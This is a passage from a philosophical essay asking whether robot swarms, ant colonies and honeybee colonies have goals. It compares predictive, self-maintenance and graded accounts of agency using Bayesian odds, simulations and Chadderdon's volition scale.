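The direct route favours an agent over a device by roughly 940 to 1, and the clumsy route does so by almost 100,000 to 1. The clumsy route gives stronger evidence because it is longer and the balloon was hard to reach, so even a poor attempt would be unlikely to happen by accident. Following a wall clearly favours a device. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" describes everything the triangle does in that case, so there is no need to say that it "wants to avoid walls".

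The change of balloon shows how much the result depends on the models the observer starts with. The agent score of 30.3 comes from agents that can switch goals. With agents that keep one goal throughout, the score was 92.1, and the observer would have attributed the same path to a device. The random path was classified as a device's with a probability of 92%, but only because the calculation compares just two models and both fit the path badly. A model that gave each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, which is better than either.

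Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and call the result a subjective probability. They also consider an ideal observer with unlimited computing power, whose devices include every possible program. Some of those programs plan ahead, so this observer can describe any agent as a device by adding the length of a planning program. The advantage of calling something an agent is therefore bounded, however long the observer watches. Dennett's Martians are in much the same position. The bound matters far less for observers with limited computing time.

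### Food under a lamp

Suppose a swarm of robots always ends up at a pile of food under a lamp. The goals "go to light" and "go to food" predict this equally well, so watching the swarm do it a thousand times would not favour either one.

Now put the food at one end of the arena and the lamp at the other. Allowing for some error, "go to food" gives the food end a probability of 0.9, and "go to light" gives it 0.1. Each time the swarm goes to the food, the odds shift by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 in favour of food. After three such choices, they are:

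9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1

An observer who began with no preference should now be about 99.9% sure that the swarm's goal is food rather than light. If the swarm had gone to the lamp on one of the three occasions, the observer should be only 90% sure.

We can also specify the content of an animal's goal by separating things that usually go together. Some philosophers doubt that "Fido believes a squirrel ran up the tree" can be precise, since the word "squirrel" implies distinctions that a dog does not make. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, replies that good data on what dogs can and cannot tell apart would let us say what the belief is about, though perhaps not concisely.

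But the odds of 729 to 1 compare two goals and leave out devices. Suppose each robot turns towards whichever side smells more strongly of food. This rule, "follow the food's scent", also gives the food end a probability of 0.9, so the odds between this rule and "go to food" are 1 to 1 after three choices and would still be 1 to 1 after three hundred.

One could also try to separate these two explanations by piping the scent to an empty dish. The scent rule predicts that the robots will go to the dish, but so does the goal, if the robots believe that the scent means food. An agent should learn to ignore the scent after a few empty dishes, but a device with a counter that weakens its response after each one would behave the same way. The observer can keep making both explanations fit the behaviour by adding beliefs to one and counters to the other.

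The two descriptions may still lead to different predictions about new situations. "Go to food" suggests that the robots would use a picture of food or a signal from a teammate if they could detect one, while the scent rule suggests that they would ignore both. A goal description is most useful in situations nobody has observed yet, but past success supports it least there. Knowing something about the mechanism usually helps in deciding how far to trust the description.

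### A goal for every behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) generalise the difficulty in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. They describe a system only by its outward behaviour, meaning the probability of each output given all inputs and outputs so far. They then pair it with an environment that has a success condition. The system is optimal if no other behaviour gives a higher probability of succeeding at least once. They prove that a behaviour is deterministic if and only if it is the *only* optimal behaviour for some environment and success condition.

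So for any robot that always does the same thing in the same circumstances, there is a goal that it pursues perfectly and that nothing else pursues as well. A robot that spins on the spot by always turning left shows roughly why. Suppose its environment gives a 1 in 4 chance of success at the first step, 1 in 8 at the second, 1 in 16 at the third and so on, but only if the robot turns left. Any other move loses that step's chance of success, so always turning left is uniquely best. A robot that tosses a coin between two moves can never be uniquely best in this way. If one move is better, always choosing it would do better than tossing the coin, and if they are equally good, always choosing the same one would do just as well.

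The second half of the result can fail for systems with limited abilities, such as swarm robots with little or no memory. Suppose a robot has to go straight on at the first of two identical junctions and turn at the second. With no memory, it cannot tell which junction it is at, so it fails if it always turns or never turns. Its best available rule is to turn at random half the time, which succeeds in one run out of four. Erratic behaviour is therefore not always a sign that a goal is missing.

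McGregor and colleagues say their work calls into question whether one can tell agents from non-agents by behaviour, even in principle. Any method for doing so must start with a well-defined class of each. If every deterministic system is a perfect agent for some goal, then no deterministic system is a non-agent unless the observer restricts which goals count.

A defender of the predictive view can accept this. The goal invented for the spinning robot is just a list of what the robot does with "success" written beside each entry, so it takes as long to state as the behaviour and predicts nothing we didn't already know from the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues' triangle did not count as an agent when it ran in circles because "run in circles" wasn't among the four goals they allowed. The result depends on restricting goals to short or natural ones, and that restriction comes from the observer.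 I think this is a real concession, because it means that behaviour can show only that a simple goal fits well. Showing that the system contains anything corresponding to the goal requires measuring what happens inside it.

### Seeing motives that are not there

People see motives without calculating odds first. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a box with a door. They asked 34 of the students simply to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others wrote about living things, nearly always people, who chased, fought and hid.

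The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg made the same point with imaginary machines in *Vehicles* (1984). One vehicle has two light sensors at the front and a motor on each side. If a wire runs from each sensor to the motor on the opposite side, a lamp on the left speeds up the right wheel, so the vehicle turns to the lamp and speeds towards it. If the wires don't cross, it turns away. Braitenberg calls the first vehicle aggressive and the second a coward. He thought people who saw only the behaviour would guess that the mechanism was much more complicated than two wires.

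People can interpret swarms the same way. For *From Motions to Emotions* (2021), María Santos and Magnus Egerstedt designed swarm movements to express six basic emotions, such as anger and fear, and asked people to match videos of the movements with the emotions. For each video, most participants picked the intended emotion. This shows that designers can make a swarm look angry by choosing how it moves, without giving it a reason for anger. However, the survey listed the emotions, so it doesn't show that participants would have thought of anger or fear unprompted.

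If people see motives this readily, an observer's description of a swarm as hungry or curious is very poor evidence that it is. But on the predictive view, a description must predict behaviour, and in these cases it can fail to. A student who thinks the small triangle fears the large one should expect the small one to calm down if the large one disappears. Yet if someone erased the large triangle from the film, the small one would dart about exactly as before, because the shapes never respond to each other.

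Braitenberg's aggressive vehicle does better, since it will turn to follow a moving lamp. But someone who knows about its two crossed wires could predict this too, and could also predict that the vehicle will curve to one side if a sensor is covered, which the word "aggressive" doesn't suggest. Someone who doesn't know the wiring would still be better off with "it attacks lamps" than with nothing. Orseau and colleagues did not test whether their calculation agrees with human judgements, so it is unclear how often it would support people's quick impressions.

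### Applying the test to robots and ants

A single Jasmine robot is similar to the thermostat. A visitor who is told that it "wants to recharge" can predict that, when its battery is low, it will probably leave its work and look for a dock. An engineer who can read the priorities in its program can also predict when it will leave. The visitor is therefore justified in attributing a goal to the robot, although the engineer has little use for one. These positions conflict only if the robot must either have a goal or lack one absolutely.

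For the Jasmine swarm, the goal description is mostly misleading. When energy is short, the inertial robots keep working and the greedy ones crowd the dock until several die, whereas a swarm that wanted energy should put more effort into recharging. The robots' rules and the number of charging slots predict this outcome. An observer would also predict it better by picturing individuals competing for space than by assuming that the swarm wants to survive.

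The "minimise surprise" swarm is more like AlphaGo's network, because its controller is a list of connection strengths from which a reader can learn almost nothing. "It settles into whatever keeps its sensor readings steady" is much shorter and would have predicted that the agents would repair their lines. But it doesn't predict which of the nine patterns will form, and "each agent moves until something blocks it" is just as short and also predicts the repair. A useful test would be to move a swarm that evolved on a crowded grid to a sparse one, without further evolution, and see whether the goal description still predicted its behaviour. If it did, the description would be justified, because it would hold in conditions that played no part in shaping the controller. If it didn't, it would describe only how the engineers chose the networks.

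The ant colony is the strongest case for this view. "The colony is trying to fill up" predicts that intake will slow as the crops fill, whichever ants are foraging, and the observer doesn't have to track every exchange. But in the wall experiment, it wrongly predicts heavy foraging on behalf of the hungry ants behind the wall. A rule about the nestmates that foragers actually meet predicts the result correctly and takes barely more words to state. One could keep the goal by adding that the colony falsely believes it is full, as one would for a person with a damaged sense of fullness, but that belief would only restate what the foragers have met.

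When choosing a nest, a *Temnothorax* colony fits a goal description better than its individual ants do. To predict how an isolated ant will choose between two good nests, an observer needs one ranking before the ant meets a decoy nest and another afterwards. A single ranking predicts the colonies' choices in both conditions. On the view that goals are whatever predicts behaviour, the colony therefore has a more definite preference in this task than the lone ant, even though each ant has a brain and the colony has none.

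## The view that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own

One school of philosophers and biologists thinks that a system has a goal of its own only if something is at stake for it. Something is at stake if the system depends on self-maintenance, which is activity that preserves the organisation that carries it out. A hungry animal, for example, grows weak and dies if it finds no food. A torpedo loses nothing by missing its target and is destroyed if it hits, so on this view it merely moves as if it had a goal, even though describing it as having one can predict its course very well.

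### A target without a need

The philosopher Hans Jonas raised this point against cybernetics, the science of feedback that Wiener helped to found. He objected that a feedback device has a target, but the target serves no need of the device. A thermostat lasts as well in a cold room as in a warm one, and switching it off does it no harm, so the target temperature matters only to the person who set it. An animal can't be switched off harmlessly, because its body lasts only as long as it keeps replacing the materials it is made of. Food therefore matters to the animal itself.

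Jonas wrote that for metabolism "'To be' is its intrinsic goal", a line that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde quote in *Defining Agency* (2009). Unlike a rock, an organism needs to keep doing something to stay in existence. According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), an article on this dispute, Jonas based his claim that purpose is real on phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view, and not on scientific explanation. That makes his version hard to apply to an ant colony, since nobody knows what it is like to be one, or whether it is like anything. Barandiaran and colleagues keep the idea of need but look for it in how a system is organised, which outsiders can study.

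### Three conditions for an agent

Barandiaran and colleagues first argue that an agent must be an individual, meaning that it marks itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by making the membrane that encloses it, which holds in the chemicals that make more membrane. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. A clock's parts are physically joined, but what counts as part of the clock still depends on people's interest in telling the time. Barandiaran and colleagues reason that if agents didn't define themselves, an observer would have to draw the agent's boundary, a second observer would have to draw the first one's, and so on for ever. This regress shows that some individuals must define themselves, but not that every agent must.

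An agent must also be the source of its activity, which is harder to define than it looks. It doesn't have to supply most of the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements of its wings. Statistical measures of influence don't settle the matter either, because a dive into the sea is physically almost the same as a fall from a cliff, apart from the first split second. Barandiaran and colleagues' solution is that an agent changes the terms on which it and its surroundings affect each other. In simplified form:

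rate of change of S = F(S, E)

rate of change of E = G(S, E)

change in p = H(S)

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of its surroundings, and p is a condition that affects how they interact. The first two lines apply to the system and its surroundings in the same way. The third applies only at certain times, and it gives the agent its special role. A diver on a cliff uses her muscles to change p from standing on solid ground to falling freely, and gravity then supplies most of the energy. Someone blown off the same cliff by a gust of wind falls in the same way, but he hasn't changed p himself. A cell that takes in water by passive osmosis fails this condition. So does a kitten whose mother pulls it close to warm it, because the mother makes the change even though the kitten benefits.

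Finally, an agent acts by its own norms. A norm is a standard that the system can fail to meet, and it has to come from the system's own organisation instead of an observer's wishes. The law of gravity is not a norm for planets, because they cannot fail to follow it. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body, but no norm guides them, so they aren't actions. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, because its organisation will break down if it doesn't eat. The litter robots' pile has no such norm, since no level of litter is a failure for the robots. Barandiaran (2025) writes in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that goals take the place of equilibria in agents.

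Barandiaran and colleagues then describe a type of organisation that would meet all three conditions. It is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, makes at least one other possible, and would tend to die out without the others. The network also adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help keep some of these processes going. The definition doesn't mention chemistry, and they explicitly allow networks made of brain activity, habits or social practices. A hunger striker can therefore act by her own norms, because she may be sustaining a way of life rather than her body. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk also notes that a system needn't be alive to meet the three conditions, and uses them to ask whether groups can be autonomous agents.

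### How a honeybee colony manages its workers

An insect colony is a promising candidate for such a network, since its workers raise the larvae that will replace them. Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno (2019), in *Revising the Superorganism*, argue that a honeybee colony also regulates its own members. They are responding to a view Bonabeau and colleagues helped develop, that local interactions explain a colony's behavior without any higher level of control.

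Their first example is how worker bees change jobs as they age. A worker typically nurses larvae from about day 2 to day 11, does other work in the nest until about day 18, and then forages. Juvenile hormone speeds this development and a protein called vitellogenin slows it. When foragers hand over nectar, they also pass on a chemical that slows younger bees' progress to foraging. If many foragers die, less of the chemical circulates and younger bees take their places. Canciani and colleagues call this a first-order signal, because the foragers are regulating the number of foragers. Soldiers in some *Pheidole* ants similarly limit their own numbers with a scent that stops larvae from becoming soldiers.

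The queen and larvae, which are not part of the workers' sequence of jobs, also produce signals. The queen's scent and a chemical from older larvae delay the workers' development, while a vapour from young larvae makes nest workers start foraging sooner. Canciani and colleagues call these second-order signals because they affect the workers' development but don't depend directly on how many workers do each job.

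Such signals could be useful when a swarm sets up a new nest. The colony produces no new workers for at least three weeks, so most of its bees are older than typical nurses. Old workers, including former foragers, can go back to nursing, and their glands that make food for the larvae grow again. Canciani and colleagues suggest that signals from the queen and the larvae may cause this.

Their other example is the production of queens. Any fertilised egg can become a queen or a worker. Nest workers build a large cell for a future queen, and nurses feed the larva royal jelly, which alters the chemical marks on its DNA and starts it developing as a queen. If the old queen dies, nest workers enlarge the cells of suitable larvae, nurses feed these larvae in the same way, and foragers keep foraging. When a common wasp queen dies, by contrast, foraging almost stops and the workers start laying eggs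 and turn to cannibalism, because the few second-order signals in a wasp colony come from the queen.

Canciani and colleagues conclude that a honeybee colony has a form of individuality and exerts control over its bees, but they do not call it an agent. Their two orders of signal are less separate than they suggest. The number of larvae depends on how well the workers feed them, so over several weeks the larvae's signals are part of a feedback loop too. That loop is close to what Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of an agent requires. More young larvae lead to more foragers, and the extra food keeps the larvae alive to become the next workers. The colony thus adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings in a way that helps maintain it, which makes it an agent by their definition.

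### What a colony would need to have a personality

Japyassú, Neco and Nunes-Neto (2021), in *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups*, work in the same tradition but reach a more sceptical conclusion. Biologists usually credit colonies with personality if they differ consistently in behaviour, as the harvester ant colonies did on dry days. Japyassú and colleagues point out that the Homeostat, a simple electronic device with four linked units that returns to a stable state after a disturbance, would also pass this test. Homeostats with slightly different starting settings would consistently recover at different speeds. They therefore set three requirements for how a colony is organised.

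One criterion for self-maintenance is closure of constraints, which requires a system's constraints to maintain each other. A constraint is a structure that channels a flow of matter, energy or information while staying fairly stable itself. A bee's gut and wings help maintain each other because the gut supplies the wings with nutrients and the wings carry the bee to more food. Water in a sealed, half-full bottle in the sun evaporates, condenses and falls back repeatedly, but this cycle lacks closure because it doesn't produce the glass or the sunlight that keep it going. An ant trail also lacks closure because it is a single self-sustaining structure, like a candle flame, with no other constraint to depend on. Honeybee scouts for rival nest sites come closer to closure, since the groups affect each other through stop signals.

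Japyassú and colleagues also require the group's information processing to have its own timing, separate from that of its physiology and surroundings. In an animal, nerve signals travel much faster than metabolism changes the body, which lets the brain coordinate distant parts. In a colony, contacts between members both carry information and make up the group's physiology. Scent trails and piles of food provide some separation because they change more slowly than those contacts, but they are too slow to coordinate rapid responses to several demands at once.

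The remaining requirement is regulation of the decision process itself. If two groups of scouts are competing, some further collective structure would have to intervene when the competition exceeded certain limits. Japyassú and colleagues examined seven cases and found no such structure. Honeybees choosing a nest or a food source meet only the closure requirement, and single trails of the black garden ant meet only the timing requirement. Japyassú and colleagues are inconsistent about Pharaoh's ants choosing between trails, crediting them with closure in one place and describing their trails as barely interacting in another. House-hunting *Temnothorax* ants meet none of the three requirements, although on the predictive view their colonies have a more definite preference than a lone ant has.

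Part of the disagreement with Canciani and colleagues is about timescale. Japyassú and colleagues looked mostly at choices that take hours or days, and slow signals are a much greater handicap there than when a colony has weeks to adjust its workforce. Replacing a dead queen also looks similar to the regulation they could not find, because it begins only when something has gone wrong. It repairs the colony instead of correcting a decision, so it wouldn't give the colony a personality. But a bacterium can have needs without much of a mind, and the same could be true of a colony. The 2021 paper is therefore stronger evidence against a colony having a psychology than against it having goals.

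### Robots that recharge, and robots with something to lose

Barandiaran and colleagues say that people usually call robots agents because their parts hold together and they perform well by a standard the designer finds useful. These reasons don't quite cover a robot that leaves its work to recharge. Its charge powers the motors, the motors carry it to the dock, and the dock restores the charge. Each of these processes depends on another and would eventually stop without it, much as the definition requires.

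Energy keeps flowing through the robot, but the flow doesn't produce the wheels, circuits and program that direct it, just as the water in the sealed bottle doesn't produce the glass. A Jasmine robot left on a shelf for a year with a flat battery could go back to work once someone charged it by hand, but a bacterium that has starved to death won't revive if someone adds sugar. Keeping up a supply of energy therefore seems different in kind from keeping up the structure that uses it.

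It is less clear how much of its own structure a system has to maintain. A robot that replaced its worn wheels from a box of spares would be maintaining part of its body. It might not matter that the wheels came from a factory, because the definition allows a system to depend on its surroundings. Animals also need materials they can't make themselves.

A swarm could maintain itself in this way even if none of its members did, but having one robot take over from another would not be enough. The litter robot that took over from a broken one was already in the room, so the swarm was still one robot short. Suppose instead that the robots gathered parts and assembled new robots, which did the same in turn, and that they gathered parts faster when their numbers fell. The group would then be making its own members and acting to prevent its own disappearance. It would have a need in Jonas's sense,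 even though every robot in it was an ordinary machine. The Jasmine swarm does nothing of this kind, and its dead robots were not replaced.

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed using soft materials and sensors to build individual robots that would register threats to their own bodies and act to stay within safe limits, as living things do. Such a robot would have a wider range of drives than one that monitors only its battery. But vulnerability alone is not enough for need in Jonas's sense, since a wine glass is fragile and needs nothing. A soft robot left switched off in a drawer would probably still work a year later. It would be closer to an animal if its skin cracked unless it kept finding water and using it to repair itself.

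### Does self-maintenance affect control?

Suppose two robots run the same program, but one has a skin that heals. Both stop work when their batteries fall to the same voltage, and both search for the charging dock in the same way. If motivation is part of what controls behaviour, the healing skin seems irrelevant to it, and so does whether the robot grew or was built in a factory. Wong (2025) makes the related point in *Interrogating artificial agency* that engineers can design systems with no biological precedent, so what agency is can be a separate question from how it evolved.

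Defenders of the self-maintenance view can agree that a system's origin doesn't matter. Their conditions concern what a system does now, so a cell assembled in a laboratory could qualify. Barandiaran and colleagues don't require metabolism either, but they do have to require self-maintenance. Militello (2019), in *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell*, gives a reason to think that self-maintenance is not separate from control. An organism needs to reach food to keep its metabolism going, and it needs energy from its metabolism to move. Many bacteria that live inside insects, where the host provides a stable environment, have lost genes for movement, and one species that lives in olive flies has lost nearly all of them.

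This shows that self-maintenance and control of movement tend to go together in living things. An opponent of the view can accept that, because it doesn't show that a robot has no goals if it doesn't maintain itself.

A better reply is that a self-maintaining system's standards come from its own needs, and that this affects how its behaviour is controlled. If a Jasmine robot is given a new battery that goes dead at 3.7 volts, but is still programmed to start looking for a dock at 3.65 volts, it will stop before it begins to search. Nothing in the robot will detect that the old threshold is now wrong. In a honeybee colony, by contrast, additional young larvae increase the need for food and also release the signal that sends more workers out to forage, so the standard changes with the need.

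But an engineer could program the robot to measure how its battery runs down and reset the number itself. Its behaviour would then follow its needs, as the colony's does. Defenders of the view would have to say that the robot still has no goal of its own because its activity does not maintain its body. Their opponents could accept every fact about the robot and still disagree, so observing its behaviour further would not settle the question.

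### What the view implies for the three cases

On this view, the Jasmine swarm has no goals of its own. Each robot keeps itself charged, but it does not build or repair its own body. The swarm does not make or replace its members, so each loss leaves it smaller.

Lines in the "minimise surprise" swarm meet part of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, because each agent is held in place by the one in front and blocks the one behind. This makes a line a self-sustaining pattern, rather like an ant trail. But nothing happens to the agents if the line breaks up or their predictions fail. Even in the online version, robots that score badly lose only their current controller.

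The ant colony is the only one of the three that plausibly has a goal of its own. A set of tanks and valves could copy the way the colony's food intake slows as it fills up, but running empty wouldn't damage the tanks, whereas a colony without food loses its workers and can't raise others to replace them. This view also changes how to interpret the wall experiment, in which foraging slowed while much of the colony was still hungry. On the predictive view, that result was evidence against the colony having a goal, but on this view the colony failed by its own standard, which it could do only if it had one.

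Individual ants also have goals on this view, because Barandiaran and colleagues count life as sufficient for agency and allow agents to contain smaller agents. But the most detailed evidence that a colony regulates its own members comes from honeybees, and Canciani and colleagues emphasise that species differ. Nobody has yet shown that the *Camponotus* colonies in the feeding experiments have similar second-order signals.

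## The view that agency comes in degrees

A honeybee colony is an agent under one definition of self-maintenance, but its decisions don't meet stricter requirements from the same school. Ismael's line between the ship and the slime mould has the same kind of problem. People who think agency comes in degrees would expect this, because on their view any line will leave some system hard to classify. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), objects to treating a definition of agency as a checklist that a thing either passes or fails, because he doesn't think agency is that kind of phenomenon.

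Perhaps agency comes in degrees, as baldness does, and a robot swarm has a little, an ant colony more, and a dog much more. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald, but we can still tell that one man is balder than another because we know baldness is a matter of hair. Anyone who proposes a scale of agency also has to say what increases along it.

### Guidance from inside and outside

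In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea argue that agency increases with control from within. They think goal-directed behaviour always depends on guidance from a structure larger than the thing it guides, which they call a field. For example, a dung beetle leaving a dung pile with its ball keeps to a straight course over stones and through grass. Its brain contains the machinery for steering, but only the polarised light in the sky gives it a direction. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could not find their way away from the pile.

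By this standard, a rock falling down a well is also goal-directed, since gravity guides it to the bottom. Bedau used the example of a marble in a bowl to argue against theories that had this result, but Babcock and McShea accept it. They say the rock is minimally goal-directed and has almost no agency, because no part of it guides any other part.

A system has agency to the extent that the fields guiding it are inside it. Suppose two swimmers are moving away from a beach, one carried by a rip current and the other escaping some noisy children. Only the second swimmer is directing herself, because a large pattern of activity in her brain, corresponding to wanting quiet, directs the smaller centres that control her muscles.

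A system's degree of agency depends roughly on how many layers of guidance it has and how many sets of layers run side by side. A bacterium has a set with few layers that controls the flagellum it swims with. In the beetle, the optic lobe directs the brain's central complex, which directs smaller structures within it. The beetle also has separate systems for avoiding obstacles, following smells and regulating its body. Babcock and McShea warn that this is only a rule of thumb, because a system with many layers may still control its parts badly.

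Their account has some odd consequences, which they accept. A hurricane has a degree of agency because its rotating mass of air directs the eye and eye wall inside it. A bacterium has more agency when there is no food gradient to follow, since its internal processes then determine where it goes, although it will eventually starve. By the same reasoning, a Jasmine robot has more agency while wandering in search of a charging dock than when driving towards one whose signal it has detected. Its need to recharge is the same in both cases, so this kind of agency does not measure motivation.

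Babcock and McShea suggest that in many behaviours an insect colony may be the agent and each ant mainly a part of it. A scent trail is outside every ant but inside the colony, so it should reduce the ants' agency and increase the colony's. How much agency the Jasmine swarm has depends on whether the dock counts as part of it. Babcock and McShea think allowing for fuzzy boundaries is a strength of their view, but it also means one could credit the swarm with more agency by drawing its boundary more widely.

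It is also unclear how to count a robot's layers. In Babcock and McShea's examples, a large physical structure surrounds and guides a smaller one, but in a robot, a number in a memory chip controls motors far larger than the chip.

Ecological accounts of agency focus instead on what an organism can do in its surroundings. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, argues that a scientific account of agency must locate it in the causal world and show that it is indispensable to some explanations. Fulda's ecological account treats agency as a capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities and dangers that an environment presents to a creature with certain goals. Bacteria have some agency on this account, although they lack the open-ended flexibility of a thinker.

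We could measure agency by the range of ways a system can pursue its goals. A Jasmine robot can remedy a low battery only by going to its dock, so it would have no alternative if someone put the dock out of reach. When a honeybee colony loses its foragers, younger bees can start foraging, and when it lacks nurses, old workers can return to nursing. By this measure, the colony has more agency than the robot, at least if it makes sense to compare remedies for such different problems.

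### Anticipation in a simulated ant colony

Sarosiek (2025), in *From simple rules to quasi intentionality*, describes a level of organisation between simple regulation, as in a thermostat, and full conscious intention. A system has what she calls quasi intentionality if it behaves purposively as a whole without any central representation of a goal. Her three indicators are anticipation (acting before a threat appears), adaptation (changing over repeated rounds in response to feedback) and retention (preserving patterns that have worked).

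Her model is based on *Camponotus barbaricus*, an ant whose workers build barriers of pine needles even when nothing is threatening them. The simulation has a grid of 30 by 30 cells with a nest in the middle. It starts with ten workers, each of which can detect things up to three cells away. A worker that comes across a needle picks it up with a probability of 30% at the nest entrance, falling to about 11% ten cells away. At each opportunity, the chance that she puts it down depends on how many needles are nearby:

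P(deposit) = 0.1 + 0.4 × (local density ÷ highest density so far)²

This gives 10% on bare ground, 20% at half the highest density and 50% at the highest. The program also multiplies a site's attractiveness by 1.2 for every ten time steps in a row that the site keeps at least one needle, so after 50 steps the site is about 2.5 times as attractive. Every 500 steps, a disturbance halves the structure across the grid, and the workers get no warning.

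Sarosiek ran the simulation 300 times. To measure anticipation, she counted how often the program reinforced a site during the 100 steps before a disturbance. The average was 0.492 times per step. The effect did not reach her conservative statistical threshold (z > 2), so she describes it as a weak but persistent forward bias.

Even this is hard to count as a finding, because the model assumes that building begins before any threat. Its rules include an "early-activation threshold" that makes workers respond to the amount of material nearby instead of waiting for a threat. A rise in activity as a disturbance approached would be more interesting, but the average of 0.492 doesn't show this without a figure for the rest of the cycle. A rise could also have a simpler cause, since the workers need time to rebuild after the last disturbance. Running many regular disturbances and then leaving one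 out would help separate the two explanations. If the colony had learned the rhythm, activity should peak around the time of the missing disturbance and then fall, whereas rebuilding alone would give no reason for a fall at that moment.

The other two results have similar problems. The result for adaptation is that the average stability of a site rose from 790 early in the run to 7,086 late in the run. Stability here measures how long a site has kept at least one needle. The later figure is far longer than the 500 steps between disturbances, so disturbances evidently don't reset the count. It would therefore rise over time at any site that never emptied, whether or not the colony was building better.

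Retention, the overlap between the structures before and after a disturbance, averaged 0.80 and exceeded 0.7 in 73% of runs. But if a disturbance removes half the needles from every pile, most piles will still be where they were, so much of the overlap may come from what survived. Sarosiek proposes removing the attractiveness rule to see whether retention drops sharply, which would help show how much retention depends on rebuilding.

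She does not claim that the simulated colony predicts anything. She also points out that its standards of success come from settings she chose, while an organism's come from what it needs to survive. The simulation shows that simple rules can satisfy her three measures, but other systems could probably satisfy them so easily that the measures would not define a separate level of agency.

### Thirteen levels of volition

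Chadderdon's *Assessing Machine Volition* presents the most detailed scale, designed for both natural and artificial systems. He defines volition as the capacity for adaptive decision-making, which means selecting behaviour that serves a system's goals in response to differences in its surroundings and its own state. To place a system on the scale, one applies the test for each level in turn, starting at the lowest, until the system fails. Its level is the last one it passed.

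| Level | Name | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Inanimate object | None | Rocks, cups |
| 0.1 | Schizoid automaton | Acts without obvious outside prompting | Clocks, wind-up dolls |
| 0.2 | Reactive automaton | Changes this behaviour in response to its surroundings | Running engines |
| 1.0 | Value-driven automaton | Appears to be trying to approach or avoid something | Thermostats, heat-seeking missiles |
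| 1.1 | Modal value-driven automaton | Has different goals in different surroundings or bodily states | Single-celled organisms, insects, Pac-Man ghosts |
| 2.0 | Pavlovian organism | Learns new ways of approaching or avoiding things | Simple animals that learn preferences |
| 2.1 | Ideational organism | Performs a task that needs working memory | Animals that can hold an item in mind |
| 2.2 | Recollective organism | Performs a task that needs long-term memory | Animals that remember events |
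| 2.3 | Deliberative organism | Evaluates several possibilities before acting | Animals that navigate complex spaces |
| 3.0 | Social organism | Sends social signals and responds to them selectively | Rats, dogs |
| 3.1 | Manipulative organism | Picks up and moves objects | Monkeys, apes |
| 3.2 | Symbolic organism | Uses language with grammar and meaning | Humans before writing |
| 3.3 | Cultural organism | Stores symbols outside itself | Modern humans |

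A single Jasmine robot reaches level 1.1, because it works when its battery is full and looks for a dock when its battery is low. It doesn't learn, so it goes no higher. The ghosts in Pac-Man are at the same level, since they chase the player until the player eats a power pellet and then run away. Chadderdon also puts insects at 1.1, but notes that some, including ants and honeybees, may learn from rewards, which would raise them to 2.0.

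The Jasmine swarm as a whole acts and reacts, so it reaches at least 0.2. Whether it reaches 1.0 depends on how "appears" in the test is read. The fairer score seems to be 0.2, because each robot approaches the dock independently, even though a crowd of robots around it might look like a swarm trying to reach it.

The offline "minimise surprise" swarm reaches 1.0 if we accept that it appears to avoid unpredictable surroundings. The online version also tries out new controllers and keeps the better ones, which looks like the learning that Chadderdon requires for 2.0. But it has only one score to improve and no second set of goals to switch to, so it fails the test for 1.1 and stays at 1.0, below a Pac-Man ghost, which cannot learn.

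The ant colony reaches 1.1 if foraging more when the ants' crops are empty counts as a change of goals. *Temnothorax* colonies may rank higher because their preferences between nests changed with experience and they can use information about possible homes gathered before a move. It is unclear whether the *Camponotus* colonies that regulated their sugar intake would do as well on tests of learning and memory.

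Ants also signal to one another and carry objects, abilities that Chadderdon puts at levels 3.0 and 3.1. They get no credit for either unless they pass the tests for all lower levels. He designed the scale with mammalian brains in mind, which may explain the order, but other systems can acquire the same abilities in a different order. A chess program, for example, compares possible moves as a level 2.3 organism does, but without learning anything. Chadderdon says one might nevertheless put chess programs at 1.1, or even at 0.0, because they often do nothing until someone presses a key.

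He acknowledges that volition has several dimensions and that a single scale must allow for this. But the twelve tests omit a dimension that is important for the study of motivation. None of them directly checks whether a system's actions depend on what their outcome is currently worth to it. Experimenters check this in animals by making a reward less valuable and watching whether the animal still works for it.

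### Different scales, different rankings

The same change can raise an organism's agency on Babcock and McShea's scale and lower it on Chadderdon's. When a bacterium leaves a food gradient, its agency increases on the first scale. But someone who watched it only outside the gradient would see it swim and tumble in no particular direction, and would have little reason to rank it above a clock on Chadderdon's tests.

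Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) propose a third scale in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*. They argue that there is no life without agency, and they count basic life processes as its lowest level and directed behaviour as a higher one. A plant therefore has agency just by being alive, but a thermostat, which Chadderdon credits with some volition, has no obvious place on their scale.

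Agency could still come in degrees despite these disagreements. Two people can be ranked one way by height and the other way by weight, and both rankings are correct, but combining them into a single scale of "size" wouldn't settle which person is bigger. If layers of control, flexibility, learning and self-maintenance can vary separately, reporting each of them is clearer than saying that a swarm has a certain amount of agency.

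Another problem is that if almost everything has some agency, learning that a robot swarm has some too is not very informative. Babcock and McShea give the falling rock a negligible amount, which for most purposes is the same as none. Chadderdon still draws a line between a running engine and a thermostat, since he calls everything at level 0 "non-volitional".

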